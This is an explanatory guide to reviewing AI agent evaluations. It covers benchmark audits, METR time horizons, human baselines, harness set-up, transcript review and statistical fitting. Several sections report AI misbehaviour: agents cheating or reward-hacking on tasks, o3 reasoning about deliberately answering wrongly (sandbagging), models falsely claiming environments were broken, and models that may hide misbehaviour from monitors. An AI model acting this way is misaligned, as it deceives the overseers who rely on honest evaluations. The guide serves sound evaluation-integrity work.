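Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, covered the benchmark more evenly. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. In June Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, this is a share of the whole benchmark, but it includes every corrected problem, and some of the errors may have been minor. It does not mean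 that 42% of the earlier scores were wrong, since a model that failed a faulty problem might also have failed the corrected version.

None of these audits was fully independent. Epoch was correcting its own benchmark, developed with OpenAI funding, and OpenAI had put together SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also had an interest in finding unfair tests, because each one excuses a failure by its models. But it published examples that any programmer can check, and it criticised both its own benchmark and another it had recommended. The findings seem credible and suggest that one round of expert review is not enough.

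### Who the humans were

A time horizon needs a further check, because it depends on how long people take as well as on what agents can do. If the human times are twice as long as they should be, the horizon will also be about twice as long as it should be. A reviewer should ask who the human participants were, how the evaluator found and paid them, and how it handled their failed attempts.

Most of the human times in METR's original suite came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between about a minute and 30 hours. According to Witkin, 140 engineers made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR's time-horizon paper used 97 HCAST tasks and 286 successful attempts, an average of about three per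 task. Many of those attempts came from the same people.

Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and that they came from one network. Survey researchers would recognise both problems. A larger sample would reduce the random error in each task's time, but if METR's contacts work faster or slower than other engineers, timing more of them would not correct that bias. METR would need to recruit differently or limit its claim to people like those it timed.

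Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts and left out failures, attempts at tasks outside their suite, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Recordings of people's screens and voices helped METR catch cheating. METR estimated the length of tasks at which nobody succeeded.

Leaving out engineers' failed attempts probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three engineers try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the third gives up after ten. METR's method gives 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of two and four. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have recovered, and they have methods that would count the third engineer as needing more than ten hours. Those methods would give a longer time for the task, so an agent that passed it would appear more capable. Leaving out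 the failures may therefore well have made METR's horizons too short.

Witkin mainly complains that the horizons are too long, partly because of how METR paid the people who attempted the tasks. They received $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and whoever was fastest got a further bonus of their full rate times that average. Witkin argues that most people would still earn more by working slowly.

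Suppose an engineer earns $80 an hour and the average time for a task is four hours. The bonus for success is $160 however long the engineer takes, and the bonus for being fastest is $320. Finishing an hour sooner costs $80 in pay, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being fastest by at least 25 percentage points. This assumes the engineer has no other use for the hour; someone with other work at the same rate would lose nothing by finishing early. Witkin is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size. METR could measure it by randomly assigning people to hourly pay or a fixed fee.

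He has better evidence that the people METR timed lacked context. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave some people real problems from its own software, and the METR engineers who maintain that software solved them 5 to 18 times faster. So a task that METR rates at five hours might take a specialist one hour.

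How much this matters depends on the claim. Like a newcomer, an agent starts without context, so the time a capable newcomer needs is a reasonable yardstick for comparing agents. The same figure would mislead an employer who wanted to know how much of an experienced employee's day the agent could take over. METR itself published the comparison with its own engineers and has warned that its tasks resemble work for a newcomer, but Witkin is right that its publicity often mentioned only "humans".

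METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before his article appeared, but it had already addressed part of them in its paper, arguing that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that can do days or weeks of work. One of the paper's main authors argued similarly in January 2026 that if every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still double at the same rate.

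Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be the same for every task. Specialists may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one. Suppose that METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but that a specialist would need only one hour for its ten-hour tasks. Going from one minute to ten hours takes about nine doublings, but going from one minute to one hour takes only about six, so a measured doubling time of seven months would become about eleven. That would be a serious error for anyone forecasting from the chart, but horizons would still be doubling in less than a year. Witkin's conclusion that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the chart therefore seems too strong.

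Contamination could also distort the trend. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which newer models may have seen in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families METR had used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. He does not show that any model had memorised any of this public material.

The human evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This matters most for the newest agents, because only long tasks can show the limits of their ability. Cost may be part of the reason, since three successful attempts at each of the 31 tasks would cost at least $37,000 at METR's hourly rates, excluding bonuses and pay for failed attempts. Specialists with several free days are also hard to find. Where a time was only estimated, a reviewer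 can ask who made the estimate, whether they had seen agents' results first, and how accurate their estimates were for tasks that METR later timed.

### Separating the people who write tasks from those who check them

Even if every task is sound and every human time is right, the tasks may be a poor sample of the work. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay critical of METR's measure, argues that METR's reliance on tasks that a program can check leaves out much of the work people find hardest, because people can write such a task only if they already know what a solution looks like. A co-author of METR's paper replied that METR had tested whether the results held on other kinds of task. The critic conceded a mistake about those tests but still thought them too narrow. According to Witkin, no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's longer tasks,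 the half that most resembled real work.

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured one way that task writers make work tidier than it is. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's disguised records and hired two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, to turn eight events from its history into tasks. Each expert also picked the files they thought an agent would need for each task, usually about nine. Hua and Lian then tested three agents with either the chosen files or all the files that the employee in question could have seen, which numbered in the hundreds.

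When experts chose the files, agents met 76.7% of the scoring criteria, compared with 68.0% when agents had to search for themselves. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks from one company, but they suggest that a reviewer should ask who chose the materials as well as who wrote the questions.

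Hua and Lian's way of organising their checks is more widely useful. Two experts wrote the tasks, and two other specialists judged whether each criterion was fair, based on whether the employee's files contained enough evidence to meet it. These specialists did not see any agent's work or the task writers' choice of files, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. A language model then did most of the scoring, and separate experts rechecked 240 of the scores without knowing which agent had done the work or what the model had decided. Nobody reviewed their own work, and everyone received a fixed rate regardless of what they found. Hua and Lian also planted four errors in the company's files to see whether their automatic checks would catch them, and the checks caught all four before testing began.

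The experts agreed with the language model on 93.8% of the scores they rechecked. The two specialists who checked the evidence agreed with each other on 66 of the 72 criteria, or 92%. Agreement can be high by chance when reviewers approve nearly every case. One specialist approved 67 criteria and the other 69, and two people approving criteria at random at those rates would agree about 89% of the time. Hua and Lian report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.85 for the rechecked scores and only 0.21 for the evidence check. They consider the lower figure unstable because the specialists rejected so few criteria. The specialists did find one real gap in the files, which Hua and Lian repaired before the main runs.

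This arrangement is not outside review, since Hua and Lian hired everyone involved and wrote the first version of the scoring criteria themselves. But it was fairly cheap. The experts' work, including writing the tasks, took about 110 hours at $120 an hour, and the whole study cost about $18,000. An evaluator with a much larger task suite could have separate experts recheck a random sample of its scores, and a reviewer could ask to choose the sample.

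## Checking how the agent was set up and what it did

A score can be misleading even when the tasks are sound, the scoring is fair and the human completion times are reliable. The agent may have failed because its harness lacked something it needed, or passed without doing the intended work. To find out, a reviewer must examine the harness and the budget, then read the agent's transcripts. This requires more hands-on experience of building and running agents than any other part of the review.

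### How the set-up changes a score

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. If the harness has no tool for running code, the agent can only read the program and guess. If the harness deletes old messages to save space, the agent may retry ideas it has already ruled out. If one mistyped command ends the attempt, the agent may fail because of an error that a real user would have fixed in seconds. The agent can also use only a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (each is about three quarters of an English word). If it runs out before finding the answer, it fails, however close it was.

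Missing tools are a common problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%.

The rule on retries can matter far more. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt. If the evaluator counts the best of five attempts, the agent will pass about 67% of the time. If it has to succeed on all five, as some tests of reliability require, it will pass about 0.03% of the time. The number of answers allowed within one attempt matters too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cybersecurity test in which agents could submit as many answers as they liked. That does little harm when the answer is a long secret code, but on a multiple-choice test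 an agent could pass by trying every option.

The AI Security Institute measured how the token budget affects agents' performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that agents try to break into. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, an agent that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget could complete about 16 with the larger one. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity agents in which each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount, so there may be no obvious point at which to cap the budget.

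Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep a cap. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the Institute's view that removing the cap from its cyber tests would push success rates too high for it to calculate time horizons reliably. But a time horizon measured with the cap describes an agent on a limited budget, and a well-funded attacker would not have that limit.

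### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The main difference between the harnesses is memory. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations (compaction). The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains almost none of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none",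 it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff read some of the model's attempts and saw it spend a long time on every action and make little progress. The official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and in selling the interface it recommends, but ARC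 Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how such a comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. It set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, which made Astra's score look 13 times as high. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a large improvement.

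A comparison with people depends on which tools the agent and the people had. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code, and Astra built solvers and planners for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### When a score is only a lower bound

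If the harness lacked a feature that a capable user would have added, or the agent was still improving at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. In OpenAI's tests on its own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with compaction, so a test without compaction would have understated what the model could do.

A reviewer can roughly estimate how much the token limit lowered an agent's score by asking how each failed run ended. Suppose Agent A passes 40 of 100 tasks, submits a wrong answer on 35 and runs out of tokens on the other 25. With more tokens, it might have passed between 40 and 65 tasks, assuming the 35 wrong answers would have stayed wrong. METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens, and a reviewer can ask to see the result. Asking for scores at two or three token limits is also worthwhile, because a single score cannot show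 whether performance had levelled off.

Whether a restrictive budget is a fault depends on what the report claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such a budget distorts a measurement of an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not a measurement of one particular combination of model, harness and budget. Readers of the second kind of measurement only have to remember that other combinations may do better.

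A score is a lower bound only if the successes were genuine, and harness faults can inflate scores as well as lower them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, dropped one harness for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, after finding a major bug in it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports that the bug leaked data to the agent. The leaderboard team discovered this from the transcripts, after it had finished evaluating the agent.

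### Choosing which transcripts to read

A reviewer should sample successful and failed runs separately, because some successes come from shortcuts or lenient scoring, and some failures come from refusals, missing tools or correct answers being marked wrong.

τ-bench's airline tasks had faults of both kinds. As Zhu and colleagues found, an agent could pass 38% of them by doing nothing. Kirgis and colleagues looked in the other direction, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the better agents did relatively worse. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in the other eight the database or the grading was wrong. The 13 models they tested had passed an average of 20.8% of the tasks five times out of five, and this rose to 40.0% when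 Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty ones.

The models must have passed only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks for the average to double. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from dropping tasks that every model failed, and a search that starts with such tasks will almost certainly raise the score. The models were certainly more capable than the 20.8% score indicated, but 40.0% may be too high if some of the remaining tasks are too easy to pass.

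Besides a random sample, a reviewer should read transcripts that look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Faults are easier to find in these transcripts, but the fault rate among them can't be taken as the overall rate. Suppose a reviewer picks out 100 suspicious transcripts from 1,000, reads 25 of them and finds faults in 10, then reads 25 of the other 900 and finds a fault in one. That implies about 40 faulty transcripts among the suspicious ones and about 36 among the rest, so the best estimate of the overall rate is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%. Pooling the two samples would give 11 in 50, or 22%, which is too high because half the transcripts read were suspicious, compared with a tenth of the total. Almost half of the 7.6% estimate depends on the one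 faulty transcript in the second sample, so the reviewer should read more of the unsuspicious transcripts before relying on it.

### Reading and classifying them

The reader needs everything the agent saw, including the full instructions, the tools and any error messages, as well as its final answer and the scorer's decision. Without the instructions, nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule or was never given one. The reader then asks what the task's author wanted the agent to demonstrate and whether the agent did so. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

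Some cases are hard to classify even with a clear definition. In one cybersecurity task that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent succeeded by recalling a publicly known key instead of finding it. Neither the human grader nor the two models checking the transcript could decide whether this was a clear fault or a fair use of public information. A real attacker could have known the key too, so the success may be good evidence of danger but poor evidence of skill at finding weaknesses.

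Refusals are easy to miss. Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models also refused using different words. Some gave up and claimed that the task was impossible or that the environment was broken. To classify such a run, the reader has to check whether the environment really was broken, which may mean opening it and trying the command that failed.

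The opposite mistake is to treat a deliberate obstacle as a fault. CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, leaves out some software packages because installing them is part of the task. Mohl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check transcripts and found that it often misclassified the missing packages as a broken environment. A reviewer who had never set up a research project on a new computer might make the same mistake.

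Sandbagging is the hardest to recognise, and the best evidence of it is usually in the model's written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. They also cite cases where o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A reader who saw only the answers could not have known that it had considered this.

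Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why readers should record separately whether a model suspects a test and whether it underperforms. The model seemed to suspect a test in 52% of runs, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. Labelling the runs in which it seemed suspicious as sandbagging would be wrong, because the model scored 100% on both sets of questions designed to tempt it to underperform and 99.6% on a related task. But a model may answer well because it suspects a test.

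METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It argued that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more serious problems if it can catch cheating and attempts to conceal cheating. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Clean transcripts could therefore mean that a model is well behaved or that it is good at hiding misbehavior, and METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine which.

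At least two people should classify the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels. Preferably, they should not know the scorer's decision either, since a reader who knows that an agent passed may look less carefully for reasons it should have failed. When Kirgis and colleagues asked language models to judge whether τ-bench answers were correct, they withheld the official result for each run. The readers can then calculate how often they agree, allowing for chance, and use their disagreements to improve the definitions. Cases that remain unclear should have their own category.

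### Rescoring the runs

Before changing any scores, the reviewer should check whether the faults occurred in runs that passed or runs that failed. If an agent tried to cheat on 30 tasks and failed 28 of them anyway, correcting the other two will hardly change its success rate. When cheating succeeds, the rule for scoring it can matter more than any other choice in the evaluation. Such a rule cut GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

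The rule mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR published estimates under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
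| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes METR's usual rule, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use, and both other estimates fall outside it.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the agent cheated because it could not do the task, but it makes the horizon too short if the agent could have done the task honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids assuming that the agent could not do the task, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

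Some people would count the cheating as success because finding an unexpected shortcut also takes ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test should predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a fault in the test may disappear when someone fixes the fault. Their reply seems right for a claim about software engineering. For a claim about whether an agent can escape its restrictions, however, the same behaviour might be the best evidence in the report.

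The most useful remedy is to repair the affected tasks and run them again. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could tell the agent more clearly what it must not do. METR concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. A reviewer of that conclusion should therefore spend more time on those scores than on the time horizon.

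### How many transcripts are enough

If a proportion q of an evaluator's transcripts are faulty and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one fault is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A reviewer who reads 30 transcripts has about a 96% chance of seeing a fault if 10% of the transcripts are faulty, but only about a 45% chance if 2% are.

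Finding no faults in 30 transcripts is good evidence that fewer than about 10% are faulty. It is very weak evidence that fewer than 2% are, because if 2% were faulty, the reviewer would still have a more than 50% chance of finding none. In an evaluation with 1,000 runs, 2% would be 20 faulty runs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to read about 150 transcripts.

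These figures assume that the reader notices every fault. If readers notice only some, the reviewer should multiply q by the share they notice. At a fault rate of 5%, a reader who notices every fault would need to read 59 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 transcripts for human readers, who they assume notice 80% of faults, and about 120 for a model that notices half. The adjusted formula gives almost the same numbers.

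The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent, and they often aren't. METR runs each task six times, so 30 transcripts could come from just five tasks. If a task has a fault, all six runs may share it, so it is better to take one run from each of 30 tasks.

A low overall fault rate can still badly distort the result if the faults are in the runs that affect it most. A leading agent's time horizon depends largely on its success on tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite are that long. A random sample of 30 would include about four of them, and the agent may have failed some of those. The reviewer should therefore read every success on the longest tasks, if there is time, and sample from the rest.

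### Using models to read transcripts

Agent transcripts can be too long for anyone to read in full. Mohl and colleagues note that an agent can use between 100 million and a billion tokens on a single task. Even 100 million would take a person about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, although much of this is probably text that the model processes repeatedly. Evaluators therefore use language models to search the transcripts, and a reviewer needs to know how many faults those models miss and how many of the faults they flag are false alarms.

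Faults are often rare, so it is hard to collect enough examples to test how well a transcript reader detects them. If 10% of transcripts are faulty, people have to read about 1,000 to find 100 faulty ones. METR's MALT dataset (Parikh and Wijk, 2025) supplements natural examples of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations with examples that METR prompted. An evaluator who prompts an agent to misbehave knows roughly what a transcript reader ought to find, but prompted misbehaviour may be more obvious than the natural kind. Dubois and colleagues cite MALT as evidence that models are good at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking, but models may be worse at detecting subtler signs.

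Mohl and colleagues tested how well two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detect naturally occurring faults in five benchmarks. Each model checked whether the agent could access the answers, whether its tools were broken, whether it could pass tasks by guessing, and whether the instructions about the form of the answer were unclear. People then checked 742 of the models' assessments. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the guessing problems, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the tool failures. With a 17% detection rate, a model that read 120 transcripts would have only about a 64% chance of catching even one case of a fault that affects 5% of transcripts.

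GPT-5.4 did better on tool failures, catching 74%, but people agreed with only 16% of its reports, so a reviewer would have to read about six to find one real fault. Counting a report from either model raised the share of answer leaks caught from 70% for GPT-5.4 alone to 75%, though nearly two thirds of those reports were false alarms. Combining the reports may be worthwhile if people check every one, but it would be a bad way to rescore an evaluation automatically.

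All these percentages are rough because the sample contained few real faults of some kinds. The human checkers could also see what the models had written, which may have influenced their judgement, and they may have missed faults themselves. Still, the models found real problems that people would have struggled to find unaided, and Mohl and colleagues had not tried to get the best performance from them.

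Dubois and colleagues got much better results for refusals. On 400 transcripts, their model scored 0.998 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But refusals are easier to define than most faults, and only one researcher labelled the transcripts. The team then refined its definition of a refusal and tested it again on the same transcripts, though Kirgis and colleagues recommend using new ones whenever possible. A high score for detecting refusals is therefore weak evidence that the same model would detect reward hacking well.

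A reviewer should ask how accurately the model that reads the transcripts detects each kind of fault, and check how the evaluator measured this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked a sample of the transcripts its software had flagged. This shows how many flags were false alarms, but someone also has to read unflagged transcripts to estimate how many faults the software missed. The evaluator should repeat the check if it changes the model or its instructions.

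The reviewer should also be able to trace each label to the part of the transcript that supports it. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that links a model's labels to the relevant steps, so a person can check a label without rereading the whole run. Some faults don't show up in a transcript. If the scorer has a bug, for example, the agent's work may look normal, and the reviewer will have to inspect or rerun the scorer to find the bug.

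## Checking the statistics

Once the tasks and transcripts have passed inspection, the reviewer checks how the evaluator analyzed the table of results. Each row records which agent made an attempt, how long the task takes a person, and whether the agent passed. The evaluator turns this table into an estimate with an uncertainty range. METR publishes the data and code for its time horizons, so a trained statistician can redo this step without access to any AI model or private task.

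### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, as tasks get longer. Alexander Barry set out the formula in a March 2026 research note for METR. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of passing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

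horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's first published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These values come from an older task suite and are used here only to illustrate the calculation. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so 27 = 289 × 0.25^(1/β), which makes β about 0.58. The same formula gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90%, where 1/p − 1 is 1/9, and about 7 seconds at 99%.

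With this β, the curve slopes gently: each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. It predicts that the agent will pass 63% of two-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour ones. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve rather than measuring it separately. The 80% figure can therefore be badly wrong if the curve has the wrong shape, even when the 50% figure is about right, and the 99% figure is even less trustworthy.

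The choice of curve isn't based on theory. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics problems, calls the logistic curve a convenient form that doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. A reviewer should therefore plot the agent's actual success rate for each range of task lengths and check whether the curve passes near the points.

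The curve often fits easy tasks poorly, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, which gives surprising failures a lot of influence. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts about ten times as much against a curve as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. These large penalties make the fitted curve shallower.

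Barry showed how much this can matter by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the record, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

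### The range around the estimate

METR's suite contains about 80 families of related tasks, each with 1 to 20 tasks. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR reduces the weight of tasks from large families. A family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the range with the bootstrap, a resampling method. A computer draws 80 task families at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then attempts within each task, and fits a new curve to the result. After many repetitions, the range is the middle 95% of the horizons from these curves.

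Resampling only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, measured this tendency in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, eight attempts at a task give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Education researchers meet the same problem when they study pupils grouped into schools, so they would know to check for it.

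The interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR drew a completely new set of tasks from the same source. But the suite behind METR's January 2026 estimates shared 155 tasks with the old one, as METR pointed out, though it had altered some of them. The estimates should therefore have moved much less than the intervals allowed, so METR's reassurance that they generally fell within the old intervals is weaker evidence than it would be with entirely new tasks.

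Two agents whose intervals overlap may still differ clearly. Both attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both time horizons. METR resamples separately for each agent, so comparing its intervals ignores this shared effect. To find out whether Agent A is better than Agent B, a reviewer should use the same resampled tasks for both and calculate an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

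METR made a comparison of this kind when it replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals overlap too much to suggest a difference, but a task-by-task comparison of scores showed that o3 had done significantly better on Vivaria, as had GPT-4o. METR also tested each of the 170 tasks separately and found a significant difference on only three. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight, so those three are no reason to suspect that the move had broken particular tasks.

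The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the logistic curve or METR's rule for scoring reward hacking is wrong, or that the human times are inexact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertain human times widened the intervals by 14%. Resampling also can't add tasks that the suite lacks. No task in the January suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours that Lee quoted for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on extending the curve past all the data.

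### How few tasks decide the result

The most informative tasks are those near the agent's horizon. Passing a ten-minute task is almost no evidence about whether an agent's horizon is 5 hours or 12. Only 14 of the original suite's 170 tasks took a person between one and four hours, the range in which the leading agents' horizons fell for most of 2025.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes. The agent passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours and none of those that took two to four hours. The longer group seems to have had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. An agent that was merely weak at cybersecurity would have produced much the same result, and its weakness would have looked like a limit on task length. A critic of the chart added that METR had published descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on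 similar ones, perhaps without meaning to.

One of the METR paper's authors accepted part of the small-sample criticism in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. He wrote that time horizon is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently, and that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

Adding long tasks helps reduce uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, so a reviewer of the newer figures should recount the tasks near each agent's horizon and check how many of those have measured human times.

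Reviewers can also remove a few tasks to see how much the results depend on them. Barry removed the 34 tasks that METR had made public. Most agents' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Contamination was an obvious possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is just very good at this type of task, but its estimated horizon still depended heavily on a handful of tasks.

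### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code scored each choice of h and β by how well it explained the results, then subtracted the square of β as a penalty. A steep curve therefore had to explain the results noticeably better than a shallow one to be chosen. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in a small dataset. Here there was no good reason to push the slope towards zero, and METR treated the penalty as a mistake.

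The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, but the effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the agent was. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rate on those tasks. To match the real success rate, the fit has to move the curve towards longer tasks, which raises the horizon. For a weak agent, most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon, so the reverse happens and its horizon comes out too short. The effects roughly cancel for agents in the middle.

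Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low for all models, and those of earlier models changed more. METR's code still contains the penalty for convenience, but a setting makes it 10,000 times weaker relative to the data, so it has no practical effect.

Barry's note clearly explains the mistake but leaves out who noticed it and how. That would have been useful to know, because an outsider could have found the mistake by refitting the curves without a penalty and comparing the results with METR's. The newest models' horizons would have been shorter. This check required no understanding of AI agents, but it did require reading the code, because the formula for the curve was correct and the error was in how METR fitted it.

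### Other reasonable choices

After the correction, Barry tried a range of other defensible analyses to see how far they would move the results for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Use private tasks only | mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | generally lower |
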